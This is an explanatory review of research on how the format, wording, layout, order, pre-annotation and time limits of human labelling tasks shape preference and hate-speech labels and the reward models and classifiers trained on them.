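| Choice between two | Which response the annotator prefers | How strong the preference is, and whether either response is any good |
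| Graded choice, such as "much better" or "a little better" | The direction and rough strength of the preference | Whether either response is any good |
| Best and worst of four | Five of the six possible pairwise orderings | The order of the middle two, and all the distances |
| Slider with a hidden number | A finely graded position for each response | Whether a small gap reflects a preference or an imprecise hand |

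Scores depend on how each person uses the scale. If a generous annotator scores response A and a strict one scores response B, A may score higher for that reason alone. This problem disappears when the same person scores both. A slider produces fewer ties than a seven-point scale because it has many more positions, but the exact position can mean little. In PRISM, some participants scored identical responses 35 points apart.

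Choosing the best and worst of four responses yields five pairwise comparisons from two clicks. If A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, while B and C both beat D. But these comparisons are not independent, because if the annotator misreads A and wrongly picks it as best, all three comparisons involving A may be wrong.

Developers often prefer choices to scores because comparing two responses seems easier than placing one on a scale. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) gives the example of a poem about roses and a lake in Shakespeare's style, which is hard to score in isolation. However, a simple choice does not show how much better the preferred response is. A graded choice includes the strength of the preference, but the standard Bradley–Terry formula does not use it, so developers have to modify the training method to benefit from it.

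### Scores and choices on the same responses

Bansal and colleagues ran an early test of whether scoring responses and choosing between them lead to the same preferences. They had people score responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, on a scale of 1 to 7. Separately, people compared pairs of the same responses and picked one or called them equal. The researchers told annotators in both formats to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness and to use their own judgment. They then converted the scores into preferences by treating the higher-scoring response as the winner.

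| Result for 500 pairs labelled by people | Share |
|---|---|
| Scores and choice agree | 40.6% |
| Scores tie, but the choice has a winner | 27.5% |
| Scores have a winner, but the choice is a tie | 17.5% |
| Scores and choice have opposite winners | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues describe this as disagreement on about 60% of pairs. Most of that disagreement involves a tie in one format only, and outright contradictions make up 14%. Scores often tied, partly because the scale is coarse and annotators were generous. About 80% of scores were above 4, and many were a perfect 7, so an annotator could give two responses the same score while preferring one.

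Even so, the scores and choices matched poorly. They agreed on about 41% of pairs, only 8 points more than two unrelated sets of labels with the same proportions of ties and winners would. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The format may not have caused all of this disagreement, because different people seem to have given the scores and the choices, and annotators also disagree when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority view of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting a tie against a winner as half a match. Under the same rule, the scores and choices in the table agree 63.1% of the time. The comparison is rough, since a majority of three is steadier than one person's label, but it suggests that switching formats may have added little to the ordinary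 disagreement between people.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) dealt with this problem by having the same people use both formats. They took 720 dialogues from Anthropic's public preference dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, each with two replies. Thirty-three graduate students in computer science scored the replies one at a time from 1 to 5. At another time, with the items in a new order, they chose one of the two replies or neither, and said whether the difference was small or large. Two students labelled each item.

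The students' scores and choices matched on 60% of items and contradicted each other on 12%. On the rest, only one format gave a tie. The contradiction rate is close to the 14% in Bansal and colleagues' data, though the responses, scale and annotators differed.

Dsouza and Kovatchev infer that the two formats may measure different things, or different aspects of the same thing. That would fit the experiments on bets, in which people ranked the bets differently when choosing between them than when pricing them. But people also change their answers when the format stays the same. Repeat rates in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were 59% to 74%, so the 60% match between formats is not obviously lower than the match within one format would have been. To isolate the effect of format, some of the students would have had to score the same replies twice and choose between the same replies twice.

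As further evidence, Dsouza and Kovatchev report that only about a quarter of the items on which two students strongly disagreed in one format also produced strong disagreement in the other. But only two students labelled each item, so a strong disagreement can easily be an accident of who they were, and the overlap would be limited even if the same items were difficult in both formats.

The study gives firmer evidence against the belief that choices are more reliable than scores. Two students agreed on the winner, or on a tie, for 59% of items when they made choices and 54% when the researchers derived the preference from scores. But raw scores had a slightly higher weighted kappa (0.48, against 0.43 for graded choices), which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large differences more than small ones.

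Neither study identifies a consistent reason for the contradictions. Bansal and colleagues write in their abstract that annotators gave dense responses higher scores but favoured accuracy when choosing between responses. But in an example in the paper, annotators who chose between responses preferred one because it was dense, while those who gave scores marked it down for the same quality. Both descriptions concern particular pairs, so a developer cannot infer from them which format will favour dense answers in general.

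### Comparing models by score and by choice

The format can also affect which of two models looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices. Both sets of labels came from the AI model GPT-3.5 because there were too few human labels. For each new instruction, Alpaca generated 64 responses, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People then compared the selected responses with those from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 553 instructions.

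When people judged by choosing between responses, Alpaca without a reward model won 33.9% of the comparisons. Using a reward model trained on scores to select its responses raised this to 39.2%, and using one trained on choices raised it to 45.1%, about 6 percentage points higher. When people judged by giving scores, the score-trained model did slightly better, improving on Alpaca by 5 points compared with 4.3 for the choice-trained model.

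The reversal is too small to take seriously. If each result rests on one judgment per instruction, the standard error of a single win rate is about 2 points. The experiment does show that a fairly clear advantage under one format nearly disappeared under the other. Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern when GPT-3.5 did the judging and when they converted the scores into choices before training.

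This result differs from those of the survey experiments on women in politics, where both versions of the question showed the same trend. A developer who evaluates models in only one format cannot tell whether a gain would appear in another, and using the same format for training and evaluation may exaggerate the gain.

### Ties and "not sure"

Both studies let annotators report a tie. In Bansal and colleagues' data, annotators called 31% of pairs equal. The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study had no preference in 20% of their choices. Without a tie button, annotators would have had to pick a winner in all of these cases.

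Related survey research has examined what happens when an interviewer explicitly offers people a way to say they don't know. Schuman and Scott report an experiment with a question about whether local courts dealt too harshly or not harshly enough with criminals. In 1974, 6.8% of respondents said they didn't know when the question did not mention that possibility, compared with 29.0% when it asked whether they had enough information to say. In 1982, the offer raised the figure from 3.8% to 14.4%.

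In 1974, about 22% of people gave an opinion only because nobody had offered them an alternative. Their answers barely changed the balance of opinion. Among those who expressed a view, 84% under the first version and 85% under the second thought the courts were too lenient, and the two figures were again within a point of each other in 1982. On this question at least, people without much information answered like everyone else when pressed.

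When there is no tie button, annotators with no preference between two responses may choose by a cue such as length rather than at random. Suppose that 56% of annotators prefer response A, 14% prefer B and 30% have no preference. If the undecided split evenly, A wins 71% of the choices. If they all pick B because it is longer, A wins only 56%, and a reward model trained on these choices gives length more weight than the annotators with a preference did.

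A tie button removes this risk, but the developer still has to decide what to do with the ties. Bansal and colleagues discarded them before training their choice-based reward model because the usual training method requires a winner. In the invented example, discarding ties would give A 80% of the remaining choices and make the preference look stronger than it was across all annotators. Developers can instead count a tie as half a choice for each response, which would give A 71% and train the reward model to give similar scores to responses that often tie.

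"Equally good" and "not sure" call for different treatment. An annotator who chooses "equally good" has judged the responses to be of similar quality, whereas one who chooses "not sure" may believe that one response is better but lack the knowledge to say which. If the developer counted "not sure" as half a vote for each response, the reward model would learn to score correct and incorrect legal answers about equally whenever annotators cannot tell them apart. If the developer drops these labels instead, the training data will contain fewer judgments on difficult subjects.

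A "both bad" button records that neither response is good, which a choice between them normally leaves out. This helps a developer find prompts on which the model needs better responses. But the Bradley–Terry formula treats two terrible responses the same as two excellent ones when annotators call each pair equal. Scoring each response separately preserves this difference without an extra button.

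### Rewording the question to fit the formula

Fitting a reward model requires a formula for how people choose, and the question people are asked may move their choices closer to that formula or further from it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with a simple video game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised 2026). Players saw two short paths taken by a vehicle on a grid and said which they preferred. The vehicle lost 1 point for each move, gained 1 for a coin and gained 50 for reaching the destination. The researchers knew what players were supposed to value because they had taught everyone these rules first, so they could study how players turned those values into choices.

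One formula assumes that people add up the points earned along each path. This total is the path's partial return:

P(path 1 preferred to path 2) = logistic(return of path 1 − return of path 2)

The logistic function is the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. Another formula assumes that people judge the quality of the decisions, measured by regret, which is how many points a path gives up compared with the best possible play:

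regret = sum over all moves of [V\*(position) − Q\*(position, move)]

P(path 1 preferred to path 2) = logistic(regret of path 2 − regret of path 1)

V\* is the highest total the vehicle could still earn from its position, and Q\* is the highest total it could earn if it first made the move in question. The two are equal for a perfect move, so it has no regret.

Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the destination, so it can earn at most 50 − 5 = 45 points. Path 1 goes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up two coins, for a partial return of −1. Path 2 goes three moves straight towards the destination, for a partial return of −3. Path 1's partial return is 2 points higher, so the partial return formula predicts that 88% of people will prefer it. But path 1 ends eight moves from the destination, where the vehicle can still earn 42 points. Its total is therefore at most 41, and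 its regret is 4. Path 2 has no regret, so the regret formula predicts that only 2% will prefer path 1. A developer who assumes the wrong formula could conclude from the same choices that people care more about coins than about arriving.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways of bringing people's choices closer to a chosen formula, each time randomly assigning people to a changed or an unchanged version. They first displayed each path's partial return or regret beside it, without telling people to use the number. With about 40 people in each condition, choices moved towards whichever formula matched the displayed number (p < 0.01 in both cases). A real project could not use this method, because it requires knowing the values that the developer is trying to learn.

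Next, the researchers trained people to calculate and apply one of the two quantities, with ten people in each condition. Choices again moved towards the intended formula in both cases (p < 0.01). However, reward functions learned from the choices of people trained in partial return performed poorly, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of recovering the point values from that kind of data.

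The researchers then tested whether the training carried over to a new game with different point values, in which a spaceship had to reach the Earth. Training in partial return still changed people's choices (p < 0.01), but training in regret had no detectable effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate and the people trained in it reported more trouble concentrating. Untrained people's choices also already fitted the regret formula fairly well, which left less room for improvement.

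The cheapest change was to the question. Nine people in each condition answered one of three versions:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", intended to encourage choices by partial return
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?", intended to encourage choices by regret

Asking about immediate outcomes moved choices towards partial return (p < 0.05), though the researchers call the effect relatively small. Asking about decision-making shifted choices in the intended direction, but the shift was not statistically significant. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where each path ended up. The question's only significant effect was to bring choices closer to the regret formula, which the researchers had not intended.

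The p-values in the wording experiments deserve little weight. The tests compared individual choices, and each person made many of them, so one or two people with unusual habits could affect a whole condition. The unexpected tunnel result also shows that researchers cannot safely predict a question's effect from how it reads. Even so, reward functions learned from the reworded questions usually led to better play than those learned from the neutral one.

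Applying these results to chatbots requires caution. The two formulas differ because a path consists of several decisions, and a person can judge either the points earned so far or the choices made. Most chatbot labelling concerns a single response, and the researchers note that the difference largely disappears in that case. It could return when annotators judge long conversations or the work of AI agents. For example, annotators asked about outcomes could prefer an agent that succeeded by a reckless shortcut over one that took sensible steps but failed through bad luck.

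### Defining "helpful" and asking whose taste counts

A chatbot developer influences annotators more directly through written instructions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research showing that annotators use considerable discretion when they apply terms such as "helpful". Dsouza and Kovatchev left "quality" undefined to encourage a range of interpretations. Bansal and colleagues named three criteria but did not say how to weigh them, so an annotator could follow the instructions exactly and prefer either an accurate but clumsy response or a fluent one with a small mistake.

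A stricter definition of helpfulness should make annotators agree more often, but their agreement would partly reflect the definition. If the instructions define a helpful answer as one that covers every part of the question, annotators will tend to favour longer responses, and the reward model will learn the developer's view of helpfulness along with the annotators'. The developer may want this, but the labels would be poor evidence that people like thorough answers.

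Instructions also determine whose preference the annotator reports. Annotators asked "Which response do you prefer?" report their own taste, while those asked "Which response would the user prefer?" predict someone else's. The answers can differ even when everyone is honest and well informed. Suppose 60% of users like short answers, 40% like long ones, and annotators have the same tastes. If annotators report their own preferences, they choose short answers 60% of the time, which gives short answers a score advantage of 0.4 in the Bradley–Terry model. If they instead predict what a typical user would want, and 95% correctly choose the more popular style, the advantage rises to 2.9. The reward model would then score short answers as if nearly all users preferred them, when only 60% do.

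Asking annotators to predict what users would prefer, rather than state their own preference, is useful when annotators differ from users. A programmer who labels answers for beginners may find a full explanation tedious and still recognise that a beginner needs it. But the prediction depends on how well the annotator knows the users, and someone who has never met a beginner may rely on a stereotype. Developers could measure the difference by randomly assigning annotators to one question or the other and comparing both sets of labels with actual users' choices.

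## Screen layout, order and suggested answers

Two labelling projects can ask the same questions with the same definitions but present them differently. One may put every question on a single screen, while another spreads them over several or fills in a machine's answer for the annotator to check. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) used the title phrase as a new term for the effect of data collection methods on labels and on the models trained on them. Their experiment measured how screen layout affected both.

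### One screen or two

Kern and colleagues selected 3,000 English-language tweets from an existing collection, including some that earlier annotators had agreed on and some they had disagreed on. In late 2022 they recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, gave them definitions and examples of hate speech and offensive language, and randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the task. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither, and each tweet received three sets of labels under every version.

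| Version | Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both labels on one screen, select all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B | Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C | Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D | Hate speech for all the tweets, then offensive language for all of them | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E | Offensive language for all the tweets, then hate speech for all of them | 59.0% | 31.8% |

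Annotators using version D applied the hate speech label a quarter more often than those using version A, although the tweets and definitions were the same. This gap is unlikely to be chance. Each version had about 9,000 labels from roughly 180 people. *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022) found that differences between annotators explained 3% of the variation in labels in an earlier experiment on the same kind of task. If that also holds here, the standard error of a difference in hate speech rates is about 1.1 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap between A and D is roughly 4.6 to 8.8 points.

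The smaller gaps are less certain. Kern and colleagues report a statistically significant difference in hate speech between B and C, but it is only 1.4 points, and on the same assumption its interval includes zero.

The layouts also produced different majority labels for the same tweets. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the majority labels from pairs of layouts scored 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. Some of this disagreement would have occurred anyway, because each majority came from only three people. To measure how much was due to layout, the study would have needed a second panel using the same layout.

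Version A had the lowest rates of both hate speech and offensive language labels. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the layout most projects use, because it needs the fewest clicks. They suggest that some people satisficed by selecting the first suitable button, which was hate speech, and moving on. This could explain the lower rate of offensive language labels, but not the lower rate of hate speech labels. Alternatively, seeing both options together may have led people to exaggerate the distinction between them. The researchers acknowledge that they should have included a sixth version with the buttons reversed to measure the effect of button order.

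Layout can also change how much work each answer creates. In the earlier experiment, reported in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022), 1,007 people labelled 20 tweets. Some chose one of three categories on a single screen. Others answered a question that could lead to a second, depending on their answer.

| Version | Hate speech | Offensive language only | Neither label |
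|---|---|---|---|
| One question with three categories | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate speech first, then offensive language only after a "no" | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Offensive language first, then hate speech only after a "yes" | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

In the second version, an annotator could finish a tweet at once by calling it hate speech, and in the third by calling it not offensive. Each of these answers was more common in the version where it saved a screen than in the other versions, which is consistent with some people avoiding extra work. Survey respondents behave similarly when they learn that certain answers lead to follow-up questions.

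The third version could also have lost labels because someone who regarded hate speech as separate from offensive language might have answered "no" to the first question and never reached the second. A labelling screen that asks for a written explanation only when an annotator calls a response unsafe creates a similar shortcut. Annotators can avoid writing by choosing "safe", and the developer could mistake those labels for tolerance.

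### Effects on trained models

To test whether these differences affected models trained on the labels, Kern and colleagues used BERT, a 2018 language model that developers adapt to tasks such as classification. They trained separate models on each version's labels for 2,250 of the tweets and tested them on the other 750. They repeated the training ten times with different random starting points and averaged the results.

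Their main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on positive and negative labels, so guessing scores 50%. When they tested the models on labels pooled from all five versions, balanced accuracy for offensive language ranged from 77.2% for models trained on version A's labels to 80.2% for those trained on version C's. For hate speech it ranged from 68.1% with version C to 70.4% with version B. The differences are modest, and a new group of annotators might have produced a different order. The ten runs do not measure that uncertainty, because they all used the same labels.

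Kern and colleagues found that training a model on one version's labels gave it no advantage in predicting that version's labels, as would be expected if each layout had taught the models a different idea of hate speech. The choice of test labels often mattered more than the choice of training labels. When tested on version A's labels, models generally scored below average for offensive language, but they scored highest for hate speech on those labels. A developer who tests a model on labels from a single layout could therefore mistake an effect of the test labels for a property of the model.

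Measures of model performance can also miss some effects of layout. One of the study's measures, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a layout makes annotators stricter about every tweet, which raises all the model's scores without changing their order. The ROC-AUC on a fixed set of test labels would stay the same, but a moderation system that removed every tweet above a fixed score would remove more tweets.

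The study's best evidence that a layout influenced what a model learned comes from the models' predictions for offensive language. The models trained on versions B to E agreed closely with one another, at 0.86 to 0.90 on the same agreement scale as before, but the model trained on version A agreed with them at only 0.68 to 0.75. For hate speech, the models agreed with one another at 0.75 to 0.84, well above the agreement between the majority labels, so training seems to have averaged out much of the disagreement between small panels.

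The researchers tried two types of network, BERT and the LSTM, and both are old. Modern reward models are usually far larger and learn from comparisons instead of single labels. They may be better at averaging out noise, but they could equally learn a consistent shift more precisely.

In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), Reiter, Kern and colleagues had seven newer language models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs. They left training models on those labels to future work, so the evidence that layout affects a trained model still comes mainly from the 2023 experiment.

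### Fatigue, contrast and extra work

Annotators may also apply different standards at the beginning and end of a task. Beck's 2025 dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality*, summarises *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, a 2024 study with Eckman, Ma and others. Annotators in the study became less likely to label a statement hateful or offensive as they worked through the items. The effect was statistically significant but small.

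The pattern was similar in the two versions of the Kern experiment in which annotators went through all the tweets twice. They labeled 59.0% of tweets as offensive language when that label came in the first pass and 54.4% when it came in the second. For hate speech, the figures were 33.5% and 31.8%.

Fatigue is one possible cause. A tired annotator may stop looking for reasons to flag a tweet and start answering "no" by default. Kern and colleagues suspect that fatigue lowered the quality of labels in the second pass, although they did not test this. Labelling fifty tweets is a short task compared with a full day's work, so the experiment provides little evidence about longer shifts.

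Another possible cause is contrast with earlier items. After reading many offensive tweets, annotators may find a mild insult less serious or raise their threshold for what counts as offensive. In the 2022 experiment, people labelled a middle group of tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after seeing less hateful tweets, and 33% of the time after seeing more hateful ones. This 18-point gap is much larger than the differences between layouts, but it comes from a task with only 20 tweets, and the researchers describe it only as "some evidence" of order effects.

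Annotators sometimes notice that earlier items affect their scores. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator scoring texts for subjectivity said that a run of highly subjective texts had made them score the following texts lower. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (2017), Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn examined three crowdsourced datasets and found that the effect can go either way. After a low-quality item, people might score the next one higher or lower than they otherwise would.

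A decline could also occur if annotators gradually learn which answers lead to more questions and avoid them to save work. But this cannot explain the lower rates in the second pass of the Kern experiment, because everyone in those versions answered both questions about every tweet, whatever their answers.

An experiment could separate these causes. A rest halfway through should reduce fatigue but might not lower an annotator's raised threshold. A run of harmless tweets should lower that threshold without reducing fatigue. If people were avoiding follow-up questions, giving every answer the same number of follow-ups should remove the decline.

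Showing the tweets to each annotator in a different random order prevents a particular tweet from always following an especially hateful one. But if everyone flags less often as they go along, the average flagging rate still falls.

Preference labels may be less vulnerable to contrast than single scores. After a dozen poor answers, an annotator might give a mediocre one 6 out of 7. If they instead compared two mediocre answers to the same prompt, the lower standard would raise both, so the difference between them would stay the same. This is a prediction from how the task works. The experiments above all involved labelling one text at a time, so they don't test it.

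### First and second response

When annotators compare responses, one has to come first or appear on the left. Position can strongly influence people's choices without their knowing it, as when shoppers preferred the rightmost of several identical pairs of stockings.

Evidence that position affects human preference labels is less dramatic. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset in which three to five annotators usually judged each pair of responses. They scored each response for helpfulness and other qualities, then said which was better and by how much. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not call them equal. The researchers combined the three most similar judgments of each pair. The second response won in 41.6% of pairs, the first won in 36.5%, and the rest had no overall winner.

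Among pairs with a winner, the second response won about 53% of the time, which corresponds to a score advantage of 0.13 in the Bradley–Terry model. Most of the gap came from "slightly better" ratings, which went to the second response in 18.5% of pairs and to the first in 14.8%. This fits the expectation that small cues matter most when two responses are close in quality.

Position may not be the cause, however. Wang and colleagues note that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. They also suggest that the response people read last may make a stronger impression. The helpfulness scores show a similar gap, with the second response scoring higher in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%. Better second responses would produce this gap, but position could also have influenced the scores. Randomly swapping the responses for half the annotators would have distinguished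 between the two explanations.

An effect of this size does limited harm when the order of responses is random, because it then helps each kind of response equally often. It becomes a problem when position is linked to content. For example, if a developer always shows the current model's answer first and the new model's second, two equally good models could appear to differ, and a reward model trained on those labels would favour whatever features distinguish the new model's answers.

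Swapping the responses after collection does not correct choices that annotators made because of the order. For one type of reward model that reads both responses together, Wang and colleagues added copies of the training data with the order and the label reversed. This keeps the model from learning that the second response usually wins. But if an annotator chose a response only because it came second, that response is still labeled the winner in both the original and the copy.

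A more direct test is to show evaluators the same pair of responses in both orders. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) counts a preference for the first position when an evaluator chooses whichever response comes first both times. Someone choosing at random would do this on a quarter of the pairs and choose the second position both times on another quarter. Inconsistent choices therefore do not prove a position effect. Better evidence would be evaluators choosing one position both times clearly more often than the other.

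The HelpSteer2 data also illustrate how question order might matter. The difference between two responses' helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the final preference. Scores and choices matched much less closely in the two studies that collected them separately. Annotators who have just given one response a higher score may feel obliged to choose it. But the HelpSteer2 correlation is also higher because similar judgments were combined, which removes much of the ordinary disagreement between people, so the comparison does not show how much the scoring influenced the choices.

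Researchers have studied position effects much more in AI judges, which are language models that compare responses, than in people, but the results do not carry over to people. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, the judges favoured the first response on average, whereas people in HelpSteer2 chose the second slightly more often. Swapping the order of the two responses left the AI judges' verdict unchanged in only 64.8% of comparisons.

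Layout can also have opposite effects on people and models. Reiter and colleagues found that asking about hate speech and offensive language together reduced people's use of the offensive language label by about 6 percentage points. When the language models answered both questions together, with offensive language first, they used the label about 3 points more often than when they answered separately. A developer who uses both kinds of annotator therefore needs to test the layout with each.

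### Checking a machine's answer

Some projects use pre-annotation, in which a machine suggests a label and a person accepts or corrects it. The suggestion can act as an anchor, meaning that people stay close to it even when they would have chosen a different label on their own.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied how people check such suggestions. They showed 2,784 crowdworkers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. With each table came a figure, supposedly extracted by an AI, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They randomly varied three conditions, each with two levels, which made eight groups:

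- Some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to mark it as wrong.
- The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of a fee of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

The researchers measured performance on the other seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were correct. Participants who had to enter a correction rejected fewer suggestions. They missed more of the AI's errors, which is consistent with avoiding extra work, but they also rejected fewer correct figures.

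Beck and colleagues emphasise the missed errors in their abstract, but overall accuracy was slightly higher when corrections were required (68% compared with 66%, p = 0.028). Accuracy did not differ in a statistical model that also accounted for participants' characteristics and time spent.

One difficult table may have contributed to this result. The suggested figure for BlackBerry was correct, but participants had to know two ways to calculate emissions from purchased electricity to recognise this, and only 21% judged it correctly. Anything that discouraged people from rejecting suggestions would have improved their accuracy on that table.

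Accuracy also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, though they can affect training data differently. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which errors in pre-annotated data were more systematic than the errors people made unaided. If many annotators accept the same wrong suggestion, adding more annotators will not correct it.

The quality of the first three suggestions had no meaningful effect on later judgments. Participants apparently did not form a lasting impression of the AI from those three screens, though the whole task was short. The bonus made no meaningful difference either. It may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or participants may already have been doing their best.

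Participants with less favourable views of AI rejected more correct suggestions, but they also caught more errors and were more accurate overall. The researchers measured these attitudes in a survey a week before the task, but only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants completed the survey. The result persisted after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent, but they could not assign attitudes at random, so some other difference between sceptics and enthusiasts might explain it.

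Participants were best at catching obvious errors. They rejected 82% of figures with a spelling error, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of those from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. When finding the error required understanding the labelling rules, they caught only 31%. If the same holds for chatbot responses, human review of AI judgments will be least effective where annotators lack the knowledge to check an answer.

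Everyone in this experiment saw suggestions, so it cannot show how people would have labelled the tables without them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) included that comparison, using more subjective labels. Its 410 annotators read excerpts from community conversations. The main experiment used 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. For each excerpt, five people chose from 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Some worked unaided, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4.

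When people worked unaided, the majority chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had assigned. When people saw GPT-4's suggestions, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. Highlighting the suggested answers in advance had the strongest effect, raising the share of GPT-4's themes that all five people chose from 8% to 38%. Suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1, had a smaller but still large effect, with the majority choosing 65% of them.

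GPT-4's suggestions made data-based vaccination decisions appear more common in the conversations. Unaided annotators found only 4 excerpts in which someone described making such a decision, while annotators who saw the suggestions listed beside the text found 19.

People took longer when they were given suggested answers from GPT-4, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without suggestions, though an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful may account for some of the increase. They also reported more confidence in their answers with the suggestions.

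Greater agreement with the AI does not necessarily mean worse labels. The themes were open to interpretation, and Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that the suggestions may have taught newcomers how to apply the themes. Failure rates on basic comprehension questions did not change significantly, so people had not simply stopped reading.

The clearest problem arises when a developer uses assisted labels to evaluate the model that made the suggestions. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. GPT-4's own labels were the same in both comparisons. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

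The same could happen with preference labels if annotators saw an AI judge's choice before making their own. The reward model would learn more of the AI's preferences, and the AI judge would appear to match human opinion better than it does. Showing the AI's opinion only after a first choice, as in PrivacyAlign, reduces this risk. A developer who saves the first and revised choices can also measure how often the AI's opinion changes people's minds, and in which direction.

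## Time limits, workload and fatigue

Comparing two long answers properly can take several minutes. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators each compared 60 pairs of stories of about 450 words each and rated them on six qualities. The median time was 5.2 minutes per pair. An annotator with one minute per pair would have to skip something, most likely fact-checking, because length, fluent writing and a confident tone are visible almost at once, while noticing a false date requires knowing the correct one or looking it up.

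### Speed and accuracy

Psychologists explain the trade-off between speed and accuracy with models of evidence accumulation. Roger Ratcliff introduced the best-known version, the diffusion model, in 1978. In this model, a person keeps a running total of evidence as it comes in and answers when the total reaches a threshold for one option or the other. Because the evidence is noisy, the total sometimes reaches the wrong threshold first.

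Let v be the average evidence per second in favour of the better response, and let a be the distance from the starting point to each threshold. In units where the noise has a variance of 1 per second:

P(better response chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va))

average time = (a / v) × tanh(va)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1. If v is 0.2 and the threshold a is 5, the person chooses the better response 88% of the time and takes 19 seconds on average. If they hurry and halve the threshold, they answer in about 6 seconds but choose the better response only 73% of the time.

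The first formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with 2va in place of the difference between the scores. If every annotator halved their threshold, all the score differences would halve. The reward model's predicted preferences would be closer to 50%, but it would still rank the responses in the same order, and more labels would make up for the lost precision.

That result depends on the evidence pointing the same way throughout. Suppose response A is plain but correct, and response B is confident but wrong. For the first 20 seconds the annotator notices only style, and the evidence favours B by 0.1 per second. The annotator then starts checking facts, and the evidence favours A by 0.2 per second. With a deadline instead of a threshold, the annotator picks whichever response is ahead when time runs out. Annotators then choose A 33% of the time with a 20-second limit, 50% with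 30 seconds and 78% with 60 seconds. With the 20-second limit, hiring more annotators would make the wrong result more certain.

Psychologists developed the diffusion model for decisions that take a second or so, and reading two essays involves many smaller decisions, so these figures only illustrate the logic. Some evidence suggests that time can change which criteria people use. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes an experiment by Flanagan and colleagues in which people decided whether someone had broken a rule. Those who had to wait 15 seconds before answering relied more on the rule's wording than those who had to answer within 4 seconds. Annotators face a similar question when they decide whether a response violates a written policy.

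### Experiments with time limits

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned time limits to people choosing between chatbot responses. The closest work is in search engine research, where people judge whether a document is relevant to a topic.

*Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, 2016) reported that time limits improved relevance judgments. Crowdworkers in the United States and India rated news articles on a four-level scale, and the researchers compared the majority ratings with earlier ones by trained assessors. Maddalena's thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, gives the full results. The table shows agreement with the assessors on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

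| Time to view each article | US workers | Indian workers |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| At most 15 seconds | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| At most 30 seconds | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Exactly 30 seconds | 0.61 | 0.50 |

A maximum time alone made little difference on this measure. The large gain among American workers came when they saw the article for exactly 30 seconds and could not answer sooner. When there was no limit, the median judgment took 13 seconds, and more than three quarters took less than 30. So the "limit" probably made most workers look at the article for longer, and it may have helped by stopping them from rushing.

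Very short time limits lowered quality. American workers' agreement with the assessors was 0.52 with a 15-second limit and 0.39 with a 3-second limit, under which they usually answered after the article had disappeared. But everyone in that experiment started with the longest limit and finished with the shortest, so the order may have contributed to the drop.

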